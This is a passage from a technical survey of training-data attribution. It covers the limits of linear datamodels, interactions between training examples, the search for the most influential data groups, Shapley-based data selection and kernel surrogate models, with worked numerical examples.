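At p = 0.9, the linear datamodel fits random subsets well but overstates the effect of removing the group more than threefold. At p = 0.5, it fits much worse and understates the effect by about the same factor. A better fit on random subsets therefore does not guarantee a better prediction for the group.

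Non-additive effects can arise whenever a task combines facts from different parts of the training data. Heidari and colleagues prove that if each test question needs a fixed set of training groups, the interaction degree of average accuracy is the size of the largest such set. On a version of their artificial addition task with 24 training groups, a linear datamodel had a normalised squared error of 0.669, compared with 0.071 for their best surrogate model, which can represent interactions of any degree.

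### Noise stability

If swapping some of the training data barely changes an outcome, the outcome can't depend much on large combinations of examples, because a swap breaks up large combinations far more often than small ones. Saunshi and colleagues use this to measure linearity.

Draw a random subset S. To get a second subset S′, keep each example's status (in or out) with probability ρ, and otherwise redraw it with inclusion probability p. S′ is then a random subset of the same kind as S. With 50,000 examples, p = ½ and ρ = 0.9, about 2,500 examples change status. The noise stability h(ρ) is the average of v(S)v(S′). Each φᵢ has correlation ρ between the two subsets, so a product of j of them has correlation ρʲ, and

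h(ρ) = W₀ + W₁ρ + W₂ρ² + W₃ρ³ + …

where W₀ is the square of the average outcome. At ρ = 0.9, first-degree weight enters at 90% of its size and twentieth-degree weight at 12%.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper bounds the error of the best linear datamodel in terms of noise stability. Divide h(ρ) by h(1), which is the total weight including W₀, to get the normalised stability h̄(ρ). The lost stability, 1 − h̄(ρ), adds up the losses at every degree, and all the weight at degree 2 or higher loses at least a fraction 1 − ρ². Hence

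(W₂ + W₃ + …) / h(1) ≤ (1 − h̄(ρ)) / (1 − ρ²)

If the normalised stability is 0.95 at ρ = 0.5, for instance, the interactions hold at most 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%, of the total weight.

A normalised stability close to 1 is hard to interpret as evidence of near-linearity because the denominator includes W₀, which is unrelated to how the outcome varies between subsets.

Suppose a test image's margin has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across subsets. W₀ is the squared mean, 25, and the other weights add up to the variance, 0.25. The normalised stability is then at least 25/25.25, or 0.99, even if interactions cause all of the variation. A linear datamodel could explain none of the variance.

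Low noise stability is also ambiguous for a test image near the decision boundary, because the average margin is close to 0 and so W₀ is too. If W₀ were 0 and the effects of the training examples were perfectly additive, h(ρ) would be W₁ρ and the normalised stability would be exactly ρ. The bound would then be (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ²) = 1/(1 + ρ), which is never below one half. So when the constant term is zero, this bound can't show that interactions are small at any value of noise stability, even if there are none.

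### Measuring the residual without fitting a datamodel

A second method in the same paper estimates the residual W₂ + W₃ + … itself. W₀ is the value of h at ρ = 0, W₁ is its slope there, and h(1) is the total weight, so the residual is h(1) − W₀ − W₁. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a small ρ, draw pairs of subsets with correlations 0, ρ and 2ρ, train a model on each subset, and average the products of the two outcomes in each pair.
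2. Fit a quadratic curve with non-negative coefficients to the three averages, and read off its constant and slope as estimates of W₀ and W₁.
3. Average the squared outcome over random subsets to estimate h(1), and subtract the two estimates from it.

For the outcome that needs all five examples at p = ½, h(ρ) is (1 + ρ)⁵/1024. In units of 1/1024, its values at ρ = 0, 0.1 and 0.2 are 1, 1.611 and 2.488. The quadratic through these points has a slope of 4.77 at ρ = 0, while the true W₁ is 5. Since h(1) is 32, the estimated residual is 32 − 1 − 4.77 = 26.2, and the true residual is 26. The estimated share of the variance that a linear datamodel cannot explain is therefore 85%, and the true share is 84%.

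Estimating the residual to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ trained models. A smaller ρ makes the quadratic a better approximation, with an error of about ρ², but it also brings the three points closer together, so sampling errors in their heights affect the slope more. Setting ρ to about √ε balances the two effects. The number of models doesn't depend on the number of training examples, whereas fitting a datamodel for CIFAR-10 requires estimating 50,000 weights. The same trained models can also be used for every test image.

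Halving ε still takes eight times as many models. The guarantee also bounds the absolute error, so a large average outcome can make the estimate useless when the variance is small. Subtracting a rough estimate of the average from every outcome first avoids most of this problem, since a constant shift changes only W₀.

When S and S′ come from separate training runs, their training noise is independent and averages out of the product. Squaring the outcome of a single run in step 3, however, adds the noise variance to the residual. At the noise level that Vary and colleagues found for the median CIFAR-10 image, this would make the residual more than three times as large as the total variance to be explained, even if the effects of the examples were additive. Multiplying the outcomes of two independent runs on the same subset solves this.

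Karchmer and colleagues fix the random seed, so the outcome depends only on the training subset. But if a training run responds erratically to small changes in the data, their estimate of interaction also includes that erratic variation.

### Telling bad scores from interactions

A residual estimate measures how well the best possible list of scores could do, which the linear datamodeling score does not. Karchmer and colleagues use it to let someone with little computing power check attribution scores from someone with a lot. Their main example is a company that pays people for training data in proportion to their scores. A dishonest company could halve every score to save half the money, and the halved scores would still predict outcomes with a moderate squared error. An error of 0.22 might look acceptable to a seller who doesn't know that the best possible scores would have an error of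 0.022.

The seller can estimate the error of the company's scores with about 1/ε² retrained models, and the smallest error any linear datamodel could achieve with about 1/ε³. If the two errors are close, the scores are nearly optimal and the remaining error comes from interactions between examples. If they are far apart, better scores would greatly reduce the error.

To reduce the seller's computation, the company can train the models for the second estimate while the seller retrains a secret random sample of them to detect cheating. The seller then trains only about 1/ε² models. The protocol is safe because the residual estimate stays accurate when around 1/ε of the outcomes are false, and more cheating than that would probably show up in the sample.

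The residual is a single number for each test example, so it can't identify the training examples that interact. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used the 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks that Ilyas and colleagues had trained on random halves of the data to look for these examples. For each of 60 test images, they fitted a sum of small decision trees that predicts the margin from which training images were included. Each path through a tree checks whether several training images were included, so the trees can represent interactions. An exact algorithm then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients.

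The strongest redundant pairs were training images that resembled each other and the test image. The strongest complementary pairs often seemed to contribute different features, and some interactions involved images from different classes. Butler and colleagues caution that their way of sorting pairs is a heuristic. For one test image of a frog, higher-degree interactions caused a pair of redundant bird images to rank as the most complementary.

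There are 1.25 billion pairs of CIFAR-10 training images, so some will look important by chance. With 300,000 runs, the estimate of one pair's coefficient has a standard error of about 0.2% of the outcome's standard deviation. The largest of 1.25 billion pure-noise estimates would typically be about 6.2 standard errors from zero. To stand out in a search over all pairs, a pair would have to explain more than about 0.013% of the variance of single runs, which is a lot for two images out of 50,000. Near-identical pictures are unlikely to be paired by chance, so the redundant pairs are probably real. The complementary pairs are less certain, because almost any two images of the same class differ in some features. The case study does not include retraining without the pairs it found.

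### Average group influence

The weights of a linear datamodel are correct on average for single examples, but their sum can still be wrong for a group. Define the average influence of a group G as the average outcome when all of G is in the subset minus the average when none of it is, with the other examples drawn at random. Theorem 4.1 of Saunshi and colleagues relates group influence to the Fourier coefficients. At p = ½, the relationship is

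group influence = 2 Σ v̂(A), over the sets A inside G with an odd number of members

The sets with one member contribute the sum of the datamodel weights. Group influence differs from that sum because of triples, sets of five, and so on. Pairs contribute nothing at p = 1/2, because φₐφ_b is 1 both when the two examples are in and when they are both out. This is why the sum of weights was correct for the group of two in the first table. At other values of p, each pair's coefficient is multiplied by (1 − 2p)/(p(1 − p)).

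For the five complementary examples, the single terms contribute 10/32, the ten triples 20/32 and the set of five 2/32, which add up to the correct total of 1. A group of k examples has 2ᵏ⁻¹ subsets with an odd number of members, but only k of them are single examples. Saunshi and colleagues point out that linearity can therefore fail by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the group. In the all-or-nothing example, the factor is 2ᵏ⁻¹/k, or about 51 for ten examples.

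Similar failures occur when the requirement is less strict. Suppose a training set contains 100 similar examples and the model answers a question correctly if at least 30 of them are in the subset. At p = ½, a subset contains 50 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the model almost always answers correctly. The table compares this case with one where the model needs at least 50.

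| Group size | Needs 30: sum of weights | Needs 30: group influence | Needs 50: sum of weights | Needs 50: group influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00014 | 0.00049 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.00028 | 0.0092 | 1.59 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 0.00056 | 0.45 | 3.18 | 1.00 |

When the model needs 30 examples to answer correctly, the sum of individual influences underestimates the effect of removing ten examples by a factor of 3.5, twenty by a factor of 33, and forty by a factor of about 800. A model trained on a random half of the data answers wrongly only about 16 times in a million, so an ordinary test on random halves would almost certainly miss this error. When the model needs 50 examples, the sum is fairly accurate for removing ten but too large for bigger groups, because the sum keeps growing while the group's actual influence can't exceed 1.

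Saunshi and colleagues also discuss why the effects of groups so often add up in practice. In the threshold example, they roughly add up when the threshold is near the typical count and the group is no larger than the random variation in that count, because adding or removing the group then changes the chance of success along a nearly straight part of the curve. Effects can also add up because the outcome has no step, as when each example adds a fixed amount to the margin. Noise stability is a more general reason, since networks trained on largely overlapping subsets tend to behave alike, and a function that is stable in this sense has little weight at high degrees. But that argument is about average squared error, which rare failures like those in the "needs 30" columns hardly affect.

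### Random subsets and the full dataset

People who ask what would happen without a group usually mean its removal from the full dataset, where nothing else is missing. At p = ½, the full dataset is the point where every φᵢ equals 1, and removing G changes φᵢ to −1 for each member. The group removal effect is therefore

v(D without G) − v(D) = −2 Σ v̂(A), over all sets A that share an odd number of members with G

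Average group influence depends only on the coefficients of sets that lie inside G. The effect of removing G from the full dataset also depends on the coefficients of sets that combine members of G with outside examples. The terms for these mixed sets cancel in an average over random subsets, where each outside example is present half the time, but not in the full dataset, where every outside example is present. Even for a single example, the datamodel weight uses one coefficient, while the leave-one-out effect uses the coefficient of every set that contains the example.

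A linear datamodel with a small residual can still predict the full dataset badly, because the residual is a sum of squared coefficients and a prediction for the full dataset is a sum of the coefficients themselves. If an outcome needs all 20 members of a group, it has about a million coefficients of about one millionth each. Over random halves of the training set, the best linear datamodel has an average squared error of less than one in a million. For the full dataset, it predicts 0.00002, but the true outcome is 1.

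Random subsets with a larger p are closer to the full dataset, but the group of five shows that even p = 0.9 may not be close enough. As p approaches 1, each weight approaches the exact leave-one-out effect, which is yet another quantity. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* gives a related condition for training tasks, where the coefficients of a linear surrogate approximate influence functions when second-order interactions between tasks are nearly zero. When the interactions are larger, the two can differ without either being wrong, because they measure different things.

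The check on data payments has the same limit, because it shows only that the scores are nearly the best possible for predicting outcomes on random subsets.

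## Groups chosen for their influence

A random half of the training data almost never omits a whole cluster of similar examples, but people who use attribution scores often select such clusters. They rank the examples and either remove the top group to test a conclusion or keep it to train a better model. Ranking changes which interactions the group contains. In a random group, some pairs of examples amplify each other's effects and others offset them, so much of the interaction cancels. The examples in a top-ranked group all change the result in the same direction, and such examples tend to be similar.

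In linear regression with one feature and no intercept, removing a group that holds a share s of the squared feature values changes any prediction by exactly 1/(1 − s) times the sum of its members' first-order effects. If every member raises the prediction, the joint effect is larger than the sum of the leave-one-out effects. In a random group, some members raise the prediction and others lower it, so the difference between the joint effect and that sum can be positive or negative.

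A ranking can also miss the examples that matter most, because redundant examples often have small individual scores.

### The search for the most influential group

The general problem is to find the k or fewer training examples whose removal changes a target function the most. Economists care about this because a conclusion that depends on a few people may not hold elsewhere. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential microcredit trial with more than 16,500 households. Broderick, Giordano and Meager showed in 2020 that removing 15 of them reverses the sign of the result and makes it statistically significant.

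Checking every group is impossible in practice. At one second per analysis, trying every set of 16 households would take over 10⁴⁶ years. For a closely related problem in linear regression, Moitra and Rohatgi (2023) proved that the computation must grow as the number of examples raised to a power proportional to the number of coefficients.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager therefore used an additive shortcut:

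1. Fit the model once on all the data.
2. Compute each example's first-order influence on the target.
3. Sort the examples and take the k with the largest influence in the chosen direction.
4. Add up their influences to predict the effect of removing them all.

The shortcut requires fitting the model once and sorting the examples once by estimated influence, and it works for any model with a smooth loss and any smooth target. Because the estimated effect of removing a group is the sum of the estimates for its examples, the top k examples have the largest estimated effect of any group of size k, but another group may have a larger actual effect.

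### Why ranking fails even in linear regression

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that ranking examples by first-order influence can fail in ordinary linear regression, even when only one example is removed (k = 1). First-order influence leaves out the factor 1/(1 − hᵢᵢ), where hᵢᵢ is the example's leverage, so it can rank a high-leverage example below one whose removal matters less.

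Ranking by exact leave-one-out effects solves the problem for k = 1, but not for larger groups. One reason is what they call amplification, in which the joint effect is much larger than the sum. For c identical copies of an example, each with leverage h, removing all the copies has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. This ratio has no upper limit as h approaches 1/c. Suppose a dataset contains two pairs of copies, P and Q, with no cross-leverage between the pairs:

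| Pair | Leverage of each copy | Effect of removing one copy | Sum for two copies | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Q | 0.1 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.4 |

A ranking by exact individual effects selects Q, although removing P has nearly twice the effect.

The other reason is cancellation, in which removing an additional example reduces the effect, even though removing that example alone has a positive effect. Suppose examples a and b each have leverage 0.5, and the cross-leverage between them is 0.4. Their residuals are 10 and −10, and their cross-leverages with the test input are −0.1 and 0.02. Removing a alone raises the prediction by 2, and removing b alone raises it by 0.4, but removing both raises it by only 1.33.

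The two examples have similar features and opposite errors, so each partly offsets the other's pull on the fit. If only a is removed, b pulls the fit in its own direction, which causes part of the rise of 2. Removing b as well eliminates that part, so once a is gone, the effect of removing b is −0.67 instead of +0.4.

Hu and colleagues show that ranking by exact individual effects finds the best group if all the cross-leverages are zero. With a single nonzero cross-leverage, they can construct targets for which the ranking picks the wrong pair. Their proofs use a test input built from the two examples in question, though the failures persist for a range of nearby inputs. These are existence results, so they don't show how often the ranking fails on ordinary data.

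### Re-scoring after each removal

As a remedy, Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma proposed in 2021 to remove the top-ranked example, refit the model, score the remaining examples again, and repeat until the removed group has k members. Belsley, Kuh and Welsch had suggested a similar stepwise procedure for outliers in 1980.

In the cancellation example, b's score becomes −0.67 once a is removed, so the procedure skips b. Hu and colleagues prove that re-scoring finds the best pair in their cancellation setting if the single most influential example belongs to that pair.

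Without that condition, the procedure can fail, since it never reverses a choice. With the pairs P and Q, it first removes a copy of Q, because that copy has an effect of 1.5 and a copy of P has an effect of 1. The other copy of Q then has an effect of 1.9, so the procedure removes that one too and never finds P. To find P, it would have to consider both copies of P at once.

Greedy algorithms are often guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible value. That guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that each item adds less as the group grows. Removing redundant examples has increasing returns instead, because removing the last copy has the largest effect. Hu and colleagues found that a second-order approximation of the removal effect has diminishing returns only if the pair terms for each pair of examples sum to zero or less. If the residuals are random and symmetric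 around zero, the probability of this is at most about 1 in 2^(n/2) for n examples.

They compared the two procedures on a regression predicting concrete strength, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms, and a two-layer network trained on 5,000 MNIST digits. The one-pass ranking used exact individual effects for the regression and first-order influence for the two classifiers. In all three experiments, re-scoring found groups with a larger average effect at every group size, and it did better than the one-pass ranking on more of the individual test points. For the neural network, the margin on individual test points varied between random seeds.

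Another experiment on synthetic data used two clusters of 50 examples on opposite sides of the true relationship. The two procedures performed similarly for groups smaller than a cluster. Re-scoring was clearly better for larger groups, where the remaining examples have to be ranked after a cluster has already been removed.

Re-scoring requires refitting the model at every step. The linear regressions took less than 20 seconds and the logistic regression took two minutes, but the neural network experiment took about 28 hours for 50 test points and groups of up to 50 examples. Hu and colleagues had already reduced the computation by removing five examples per step instead of one, approximating the influence scores, and starting each round of training from the previous parameters, which cut each round from 30 passes over the data to 8. They suspect that any improvement in the search will require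 more computation.

### Conclusions that depend on a few data points

Huang and colleagues ask only whether removing some group of at most 1% of the data would flip the sign of a regression coefficient, which is less demanding than finding the best group of a given size. They count a method as failing if such a group exists but refitting without the group the method picked leaves the sign unchanged.

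They built three synthetic datasets with natural-looking noise and found five real ones. In every case at least one method found a group that flips the sign:

| Dataset | Smallest group found | First-order ranking | Leave-one-out ranking | Leave-one-out with re-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distant outlier (synthetic) | 1 of 1,001 | missed | found | found |
| Small second population (synthetic) | 10 of 1,010 | missed | missed | found |
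| Little spread in the main data (synthetic) | 10 of 1,010 | missed | missed | found |
| Activity of two genes in mouse brain cells | 172 of 65,539 | missed | missed | found |
| House prices and pool area | 3 of 340 | missed | missed | found |
| Body measurements of sparrows | 1 of about 130 | found | found | found |
| Photosynthesis measurements | 2 | found | found | found |
| Forestry measurements | 1 | found | found | found |

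In the first dataset, 1,000 points scatter around a line with slope −1, and one outlier lies at x = y = 1,000,000. The outlier's leverage is almost 1, so the fitted line has a slope of about 1 and passes almost exactly through the outlier. This makes the outlier's residual close to zero, and its first-order influence is also close to zero because it contains the residual as a factor. Huang and colleagues prove that this influence approaches zero as the outlier moves further away, while the influence of an ordinary point need not. The leave-one-out ranking finds the outlier because it divides the influence by 1 − hᵢᵢ, where hᵢᵢ is the leverage.

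The second dataset has 1,000 points near x = 0 and ten near x = 25. The slope is about −1 within each population but positive when the two are combined, as in Simpson's paradox. The top ten points in both rankings were eight of the distant points and two ordinary ones, and removing them left the slope positive at 0.28. Removing all ten distant points lowers it to −0.99. The other two distant points probably ranked lower because they lie below the fitted line, so removing either one alone would make the slope steeper.

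The distant points also mask one another. Huang and colleagues prove that, as two neighbouring points move away from the rest of the data together, the sum of their leave-one-out effects tends to zero, even when removing both changes the slope a lot. When only one is removed, the other still holds the line in place.

Re-scoring with leave-one-out effects succeeded on all eight datasets. Re-scoring with first-order influence failed only on the distant outlier, where the group has one member, leaving nothing to re-score. The researchers could make re-scoring fail with data designed for that purpose, but found no realistic case in which the leave-one-out version fails. These results do not contradict the proofs about P and Q. An analyst checking whether a conclusion is fragile will be nearly as worried by a group of three as by a group of two, so a search can miss the best group and still reveal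 that the conclusion is fragile.

### How common are these failures?

The one-pass rankings failed on two of the five real datasets, but this doesn't show how often they fail in practice. Huang and colleagues set out to find failures, and they counted only datasets in which a small group was known to flip the sign. They also thinned the housing data so that three homes made up about 1% of the total. Without the thinning, the rankings would fail at a stricter limit of 0.2%.

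In both failures on real data, a few examples provide nearly all the information about the slope, because 99.5% of the predictor's values in the mouse data are exactly zero and most homes in the housing data have no pool. Cross-leverage is large in this situation. In all their examples, Huang and colleagues report extremely high leverage for the points that had to be removed. A scatter plot would reveal such points when there is one predictor, but it is less helpful when there are fifty.

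Once the model is refitted, the errors can only make a conclusion look more robust than it is. If refitting without the selected group flips the sign, as it did for the 15 households in the microcredit trial, the conclusion is fragile no matter how the group was found. If the sign doesn't flip, removing a different group might still flip it, so failing to find such a group with a one-pass ranking is weak evidence that the conclusion is robust.

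Summing the influences without refitting is even less reliable. For the sparrows, the first-order ranking identified the right bird to remove, but the first-order estimate of the coefficient without that bird was −0.40, while refitting gave +0.40.

For 75,000 simulated points and 50 coefficients, the running times on a laptop were:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| First-order ranking | 0.03 seconds |
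| Leave-one-out ranking | 0.05 seconds |
| First-order influence with re-scoring | 63 seconds |
| Leave-one-out effects with re-scoring | 76 seconds |
| Fastest of the specialised optimisation programs | 238 seconds |

The specialised programs, by Moitra and Rohatgi and by Freund and Hopkins, handle only linear regression, and each failed on at least one dataset. There is little reason to skip re-scoring for regressions of this size, but the one-pass ranking may be the only practical option for a large neural network, which must be trained again for every refit.

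### When a Shapley ranking selects good data

The goal of data selection is to find the k examples that produce the best model when used for training, rather than to remove the k most influential ones. A common approach is to compute each example's Shapley value, which averages its contribution over subsets of all sizes, and keep the k examples with the highest values. Some published experiments found this much better than random selection, and others found it no better.

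Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, explain the inconsistency with an example of three clients who each own some training data. The validation set has equal parts from three sources, A, B and C. In one case, each client holds data from a different source. In the other, clients 1 and 2 both hold data from A and B, and client 3 holds data from C:

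| Clients included | Accuracy if all three differ | Accuracy if 1 and 2 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only, or 2 only | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 only | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. A buyer who can afford two clients can choose any pair in the first case but should avoid the pair 1 and 2 in the second, and can't learn this from the Shapley values.

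In general, n scores can't determine the outcomes of 2ⁿ − 1 subsets. Wang and colleagues prove that for any list of scores and any two distinct subsets, some outcome function with those Shapley values is higher on the first subset and another is higher on the second. A test that compares subsets using only the scores therefore isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same holds for leave-one-out effects and Banzhaf values. The theorem covers every possible outcome function, however strange, so it doesn't imply that Shapley rankings perform at chance on typical data.

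They also identify two conditions under which the ranking is optimal. One applies when a dataset consists of k good examples and some bad ones, such as mislabelled images. If replacing a bad example with a good one never makes the model worse, the k examples with the highest Shapley values form the best subset of size k.

The other condition is that the outcome depends on the subset only through a weighted sum:

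v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ_S wᵢ), where f never decreases

The Shapley ranking is then optimal for every k. Because f can be a step function, this class includes outcomes with strong interactions, such as a model that answers correctly once it has been trained on 30 of 100 similar examples. The formula cannot represent redundancy between particular examples. In the overlapping case above, clients 1 and 2 together do worse than clients 1 and 3, which would require w₂ < w₃, but client 2 alone does better than client 3 alone, which would require w₂ > w₃.

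The experiments fit this account. Wang and colleagues trained logistic regressions on several datasets and flipped a fraction of the labels in each. On clean data, Shapley selection was about as good as an average random subset and far worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. When they flipped many labels, Shapley selection matched or beat that best subset. They measured performance on the same validation set they used to compute the scores, which probably overstates how well the method works.

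This suggests that Shapley rankings are more useful for filtering out bad data than for choosing among good data. To predict which situation applies, the researchers fitted a function of the weighted-sum form to the 40,000 subset outcomes they had already collected for the Shapley values. Across 200 noisy versions of each dataset, selection worked better when the fit was closer. When the fit was poor, results varied widely, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

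They also bound the error of the best such fit by extending the noise-stability bound of Saunshi and colleagues to functions of this form. Their version leaves out the average outcome, so the bound is always at least half of the variance. It therefore can't show that the fit is close, and the evidence for the predictor comes from the experiments.

### Greedy selection with a pairwise term

Re-scoring can also reduce redundancy when adding data, and the pairwise term from the second-order expansion of the target function makes it possible without retraining. Heo and colleagues start with a trained model and a pool of candidates, and repeatedly add the candidate that most lowers the estimated loss. For a set S chosen so far, the estimated change from adding candidate i is

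−(1/N) ∇fᵀuᵢ + (1/N²) Σ_S κ(j, i) + (1/2N²) κ(i, i)

where κ is the pairwise score and uᵢ determines the parameter shift from example i. The first part is ordinary influence. The middle part is a penalty for resembling examples already in S, and the last part depends only on the candidate.

Suppose a pool contains many near-duplicates. Each lowers the loss by 1 on its own, and each one already chosen reduces the benefit of the next by 0.1. An unrelated example lowers the loss by 0.55. An additive ranking takes all the near-duplicates before the unrelated example, while the greedy procedure takes five near-duplicates and then the unrelated example. Under the quadratic estimate, a twelfth near-duplicate would raise the loss, but in practice the benefit would more likely level off.

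The procedure keeps only one running total for S, so each new score takes a single inner product. But it never recomputes the parameter shifts uᵢ, whereas the re-scoring procedures that refit the model do.

Heo and colleagues selected training images from pools of 5,000 for MNIST and FashionMNIST and trained a new small network on each selection. The additive ranking led to a higher test loss than random selection. Its smaller selections came mostly from a few classes, with few or no examples of the others. The path correction of Basu and colleagues helped, but still did worse than random selection at most selection sizes. Selections made with the pairwise term matched the class balance of random selection and gave the lowest test loss of all the methods.

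### Selecting instruction data for Llama

The larger test used Llama-3.1-8B and a pool of about 270,000 instruction-and-answer examples. Heo and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a small random subset and computed all the scores at that point. For each of seven target tasks, they then selected 13,534 examples, or 5% of the pool, and fine-tuned the original model on the selection alone. The table gives average scores over five seeds, in percent:

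| Task | Random | Additive influence | With pairwise term | LESS | RDS+ | NV-Embed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.8 | 19.4 | 52.7 | 41.8 | 58.4 | 58.0 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.7 | 20.6 | 30.9 | 8.8 | 24.7 | 8.4 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.4 | 90.1 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 56.5 | 48.7 | 63.4 | 62.1 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.5 | 77.4 | 79.4 | 77.4 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
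| ECQA (common sense) | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 70.9 | 71.8 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 | 76.7 | 57.6 | 76.5 |
| Average | 63.00 | 57.31 | 66.85 | 61.17 | 61.09 | 61.82 |

LESS ranks candidates by how similar their gradients are to those of the target task, while RDS+ and NV-Embed use text representations instead of gradients. All three score each candidate separately.

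Adding the pairwise term raised the average from 57.31 to 66.85, and the resulting method was the only one in the table that beat random selection on every task. The comparison with additive influence is fairly well controlled because both methods use the same gradients and approximate Hessian. However, the pairwise term also corrects each candidate's own score, so the improvement can't all be attributed to interactions between examples.

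Additive influence scored an average of 5.69 points below random selection across seven tasks, but GSM8K accounts for about 70% of that shortfall. On the other six tasks, the average gap was about two points. The pairwise method's lead over random selection was more evenly spread, with gains of four to seven points on four tasks and smaller gains on the other three.

Similarity-based selection won on GSM8K by more than five points and on ECQA by about half a point. Heo and colleagues suggest that it does well on GSM8K because the questions are short, use elementary arithmetic and have a single whole-number answer, so the best training examples look almost the same as the test questions. Penalising examples that resemble earlier choices may then exclude useful ones. No single balance between relevance and variety will suit every task, and the quadratic term sets this balance from the curvature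 of the loss at one early checkpoint.

### Group selection in pretraining

When a language model is trained from scratch, the selected set is much larger and the model changes throughout training. According to *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025), individual influences diverge from the influence of the group after about a hundred examples, fewer than one batch contains in modern pretraining.

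The paper introduces Group-MATES, which measures the influence of some groups directly by briefly training the current model on them, then fine-tunes a second model to predict these measurements from relations between examples. The second model scores the rest of the training data, and clustering by influence keeps this fast enough for a large corpus. Because the second model replaces the pairwise formula, the method doesn't depend on a second-order expansion of the loss.

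*Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* reports that choosing a dataset to maximise group influence has nearly double the potential efficiency gain of choosing by individual influence. That gain is an upper limit for an ideal selector, and a learned predictor will achieve less. The paper tests the method on DCLM, a benchmark for choosing pretraining data. It measures how examples interact only over a short stretch of training, so it can miss redundancy between texts that appear far apart in the run.

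## Surrogate models that include interactions

Researchers fit a surrogate model to pairs of training subset and outcome, then use it instead of retraining because it takes less compute. The simplest surrogate is a linear datamodel. Others include interactions, but there are far more possible interactions than anyone can measure.

### Billions of pairs

The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form 1.25 billion pairs and about 21 trillion triples. Each retrained network gives one outcome per test image, so even the 300,000 networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on random halves can't determine 1.25 billion pair coefficients unless nearly all of them are zero.

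Most surrogates with interactions therefore treat whole groups as the units, such as all the examples of one task or all the documents from one source. With 24 groups, there are 276 pairs, 2,024 triples and 16.8 million subsets. Retraining on every subset is still impractical, but 1,000 retraining runs, each on a random half of the groups, leave out any given pair together about 250 times and any given triple about 125 times. The effects of groups are also easier to distinguish from training noise than the effects of single examples.

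The drawback is that the results depend on how the data are divided into groups. If two near-duplicates are in the same group, they are always included or removed together, so the surrogate can't detect their interaction. If they are in different groups, they make those groups partly redundant.

### Polynomial regression

The most direct approach is to truncate the expansion of v(S) into products of the inclusion variables zᵢ at a chosen degree. A degree-2 model has a constant, a coefficient for each group and a coefficient for each pair. Fitting it is an ordinary regression, usually with a ridge penalty.

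Suppose an answer requires two facts, and each fact appears in three interchangeable groups out of 24. The outcome is 1 if the subset has at least one group for each fact, and 0 otherwise. This function has degree 6. For random halves of the groups, one can calculate exactly how much of the variance the best polynomial of each degree leaves unexplained:

| Highest degree | Coefficients for 24 groups | Smallest possible error |
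|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 301 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 2,325 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 190,051 | 0 |

Raising the polynomial's degree lowers the smallest error it can achieve but adds coefficients to estimate. With 800 retrained models, a degree-3 polynomial has almost three times as many unknowns as observations. A sparse regression can keep just a few dozen of the products, but it has to pick the right ones from thousands.

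### Kernel surrogates

A kernel surrogate compares subsets with one another and has no explicit list of interaction terms. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which for two subsets S and S′ is

k(S, S′) = exp(−γ × the number of groups in one subset but not the other)

Identical subsets have a similarity of 1. With γ = 1/24, subsets that differ in one group have a similarity of 0.96, and subsets that differ in twelve have 0.61. The prediction for a new subset is a weighted sum of its similarities to the m subsets with measured outcomes:

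g(S) = Σ θᵢ k(Sᵢ, S), with θ = (K + λI)⁻¹ v

Here v lists the measured outcomes, K is the m × m matrix of similarities between the measured subsets, and λ is a ridge penalty. The method inverts an m × m matrix regardless of the number of interactions.

The kernel contains interactions of every degree. In the Fourier coordinates for random halves, it is a sum over all products of groups, with the weight of a product of j groups proportional to tanh(γ/2)ʲ. At γ = 1/24, each extra group divides the weight by about 48. The ridge penalty therefore suppresses high-degree interactions unless the data strongly support them, and it penalizes all pairs equally, whether or not the two groups have anything in common.

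The paper proves that this kernel can reproduce any outcome function exactly. The proof uses the outcome of every subset, so it provides little evidence about accuracy when only a few hundred models are retrained.

### Estimating the outcomes without retraining

To avoid retraining m models, the paper replaces the network with its linear approximation around the pretrained parameters. The estimate has four steps:

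1. Compute the pretrained model's outputs and gradients once for every training and test example.
2. Compress the gradients with a random projection.
3. For each subset, fit a regression that uses the compressed gradients of its examples as features and starts from the pretrained outputs.
4. Calculate the test loss of the fitted regression, and use it as the outcome for that subset.

Step 3 takes seconds on ordinary processors. The approximation is linear in the parameters, but it can represent interactions because each subset gets its own fit, and two redundant groups supply the same information to that fit. It leaves out any interaction that arises because training changes the gradients.

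In four settings, the average error of the linear approximation was between 0.4% and 2.4% of the model's output. That is a small share of the output, but the surrogate has to predict differences in output between subsets, and those may also be only a few percent.

### When linear surrogates match influence functions

The same paper derives what a linear surrogate estimates when interactions are present. Give each task a weight between 0 and 1, and expand the outcome to second order around the point where every weight is 1. Let gₖ be the slope for task k and Hₖⱼ the mixed second derivative for tasks k and j. If each subset includes every task with probability p, the linear surrogate's coefficient for task k is approximately

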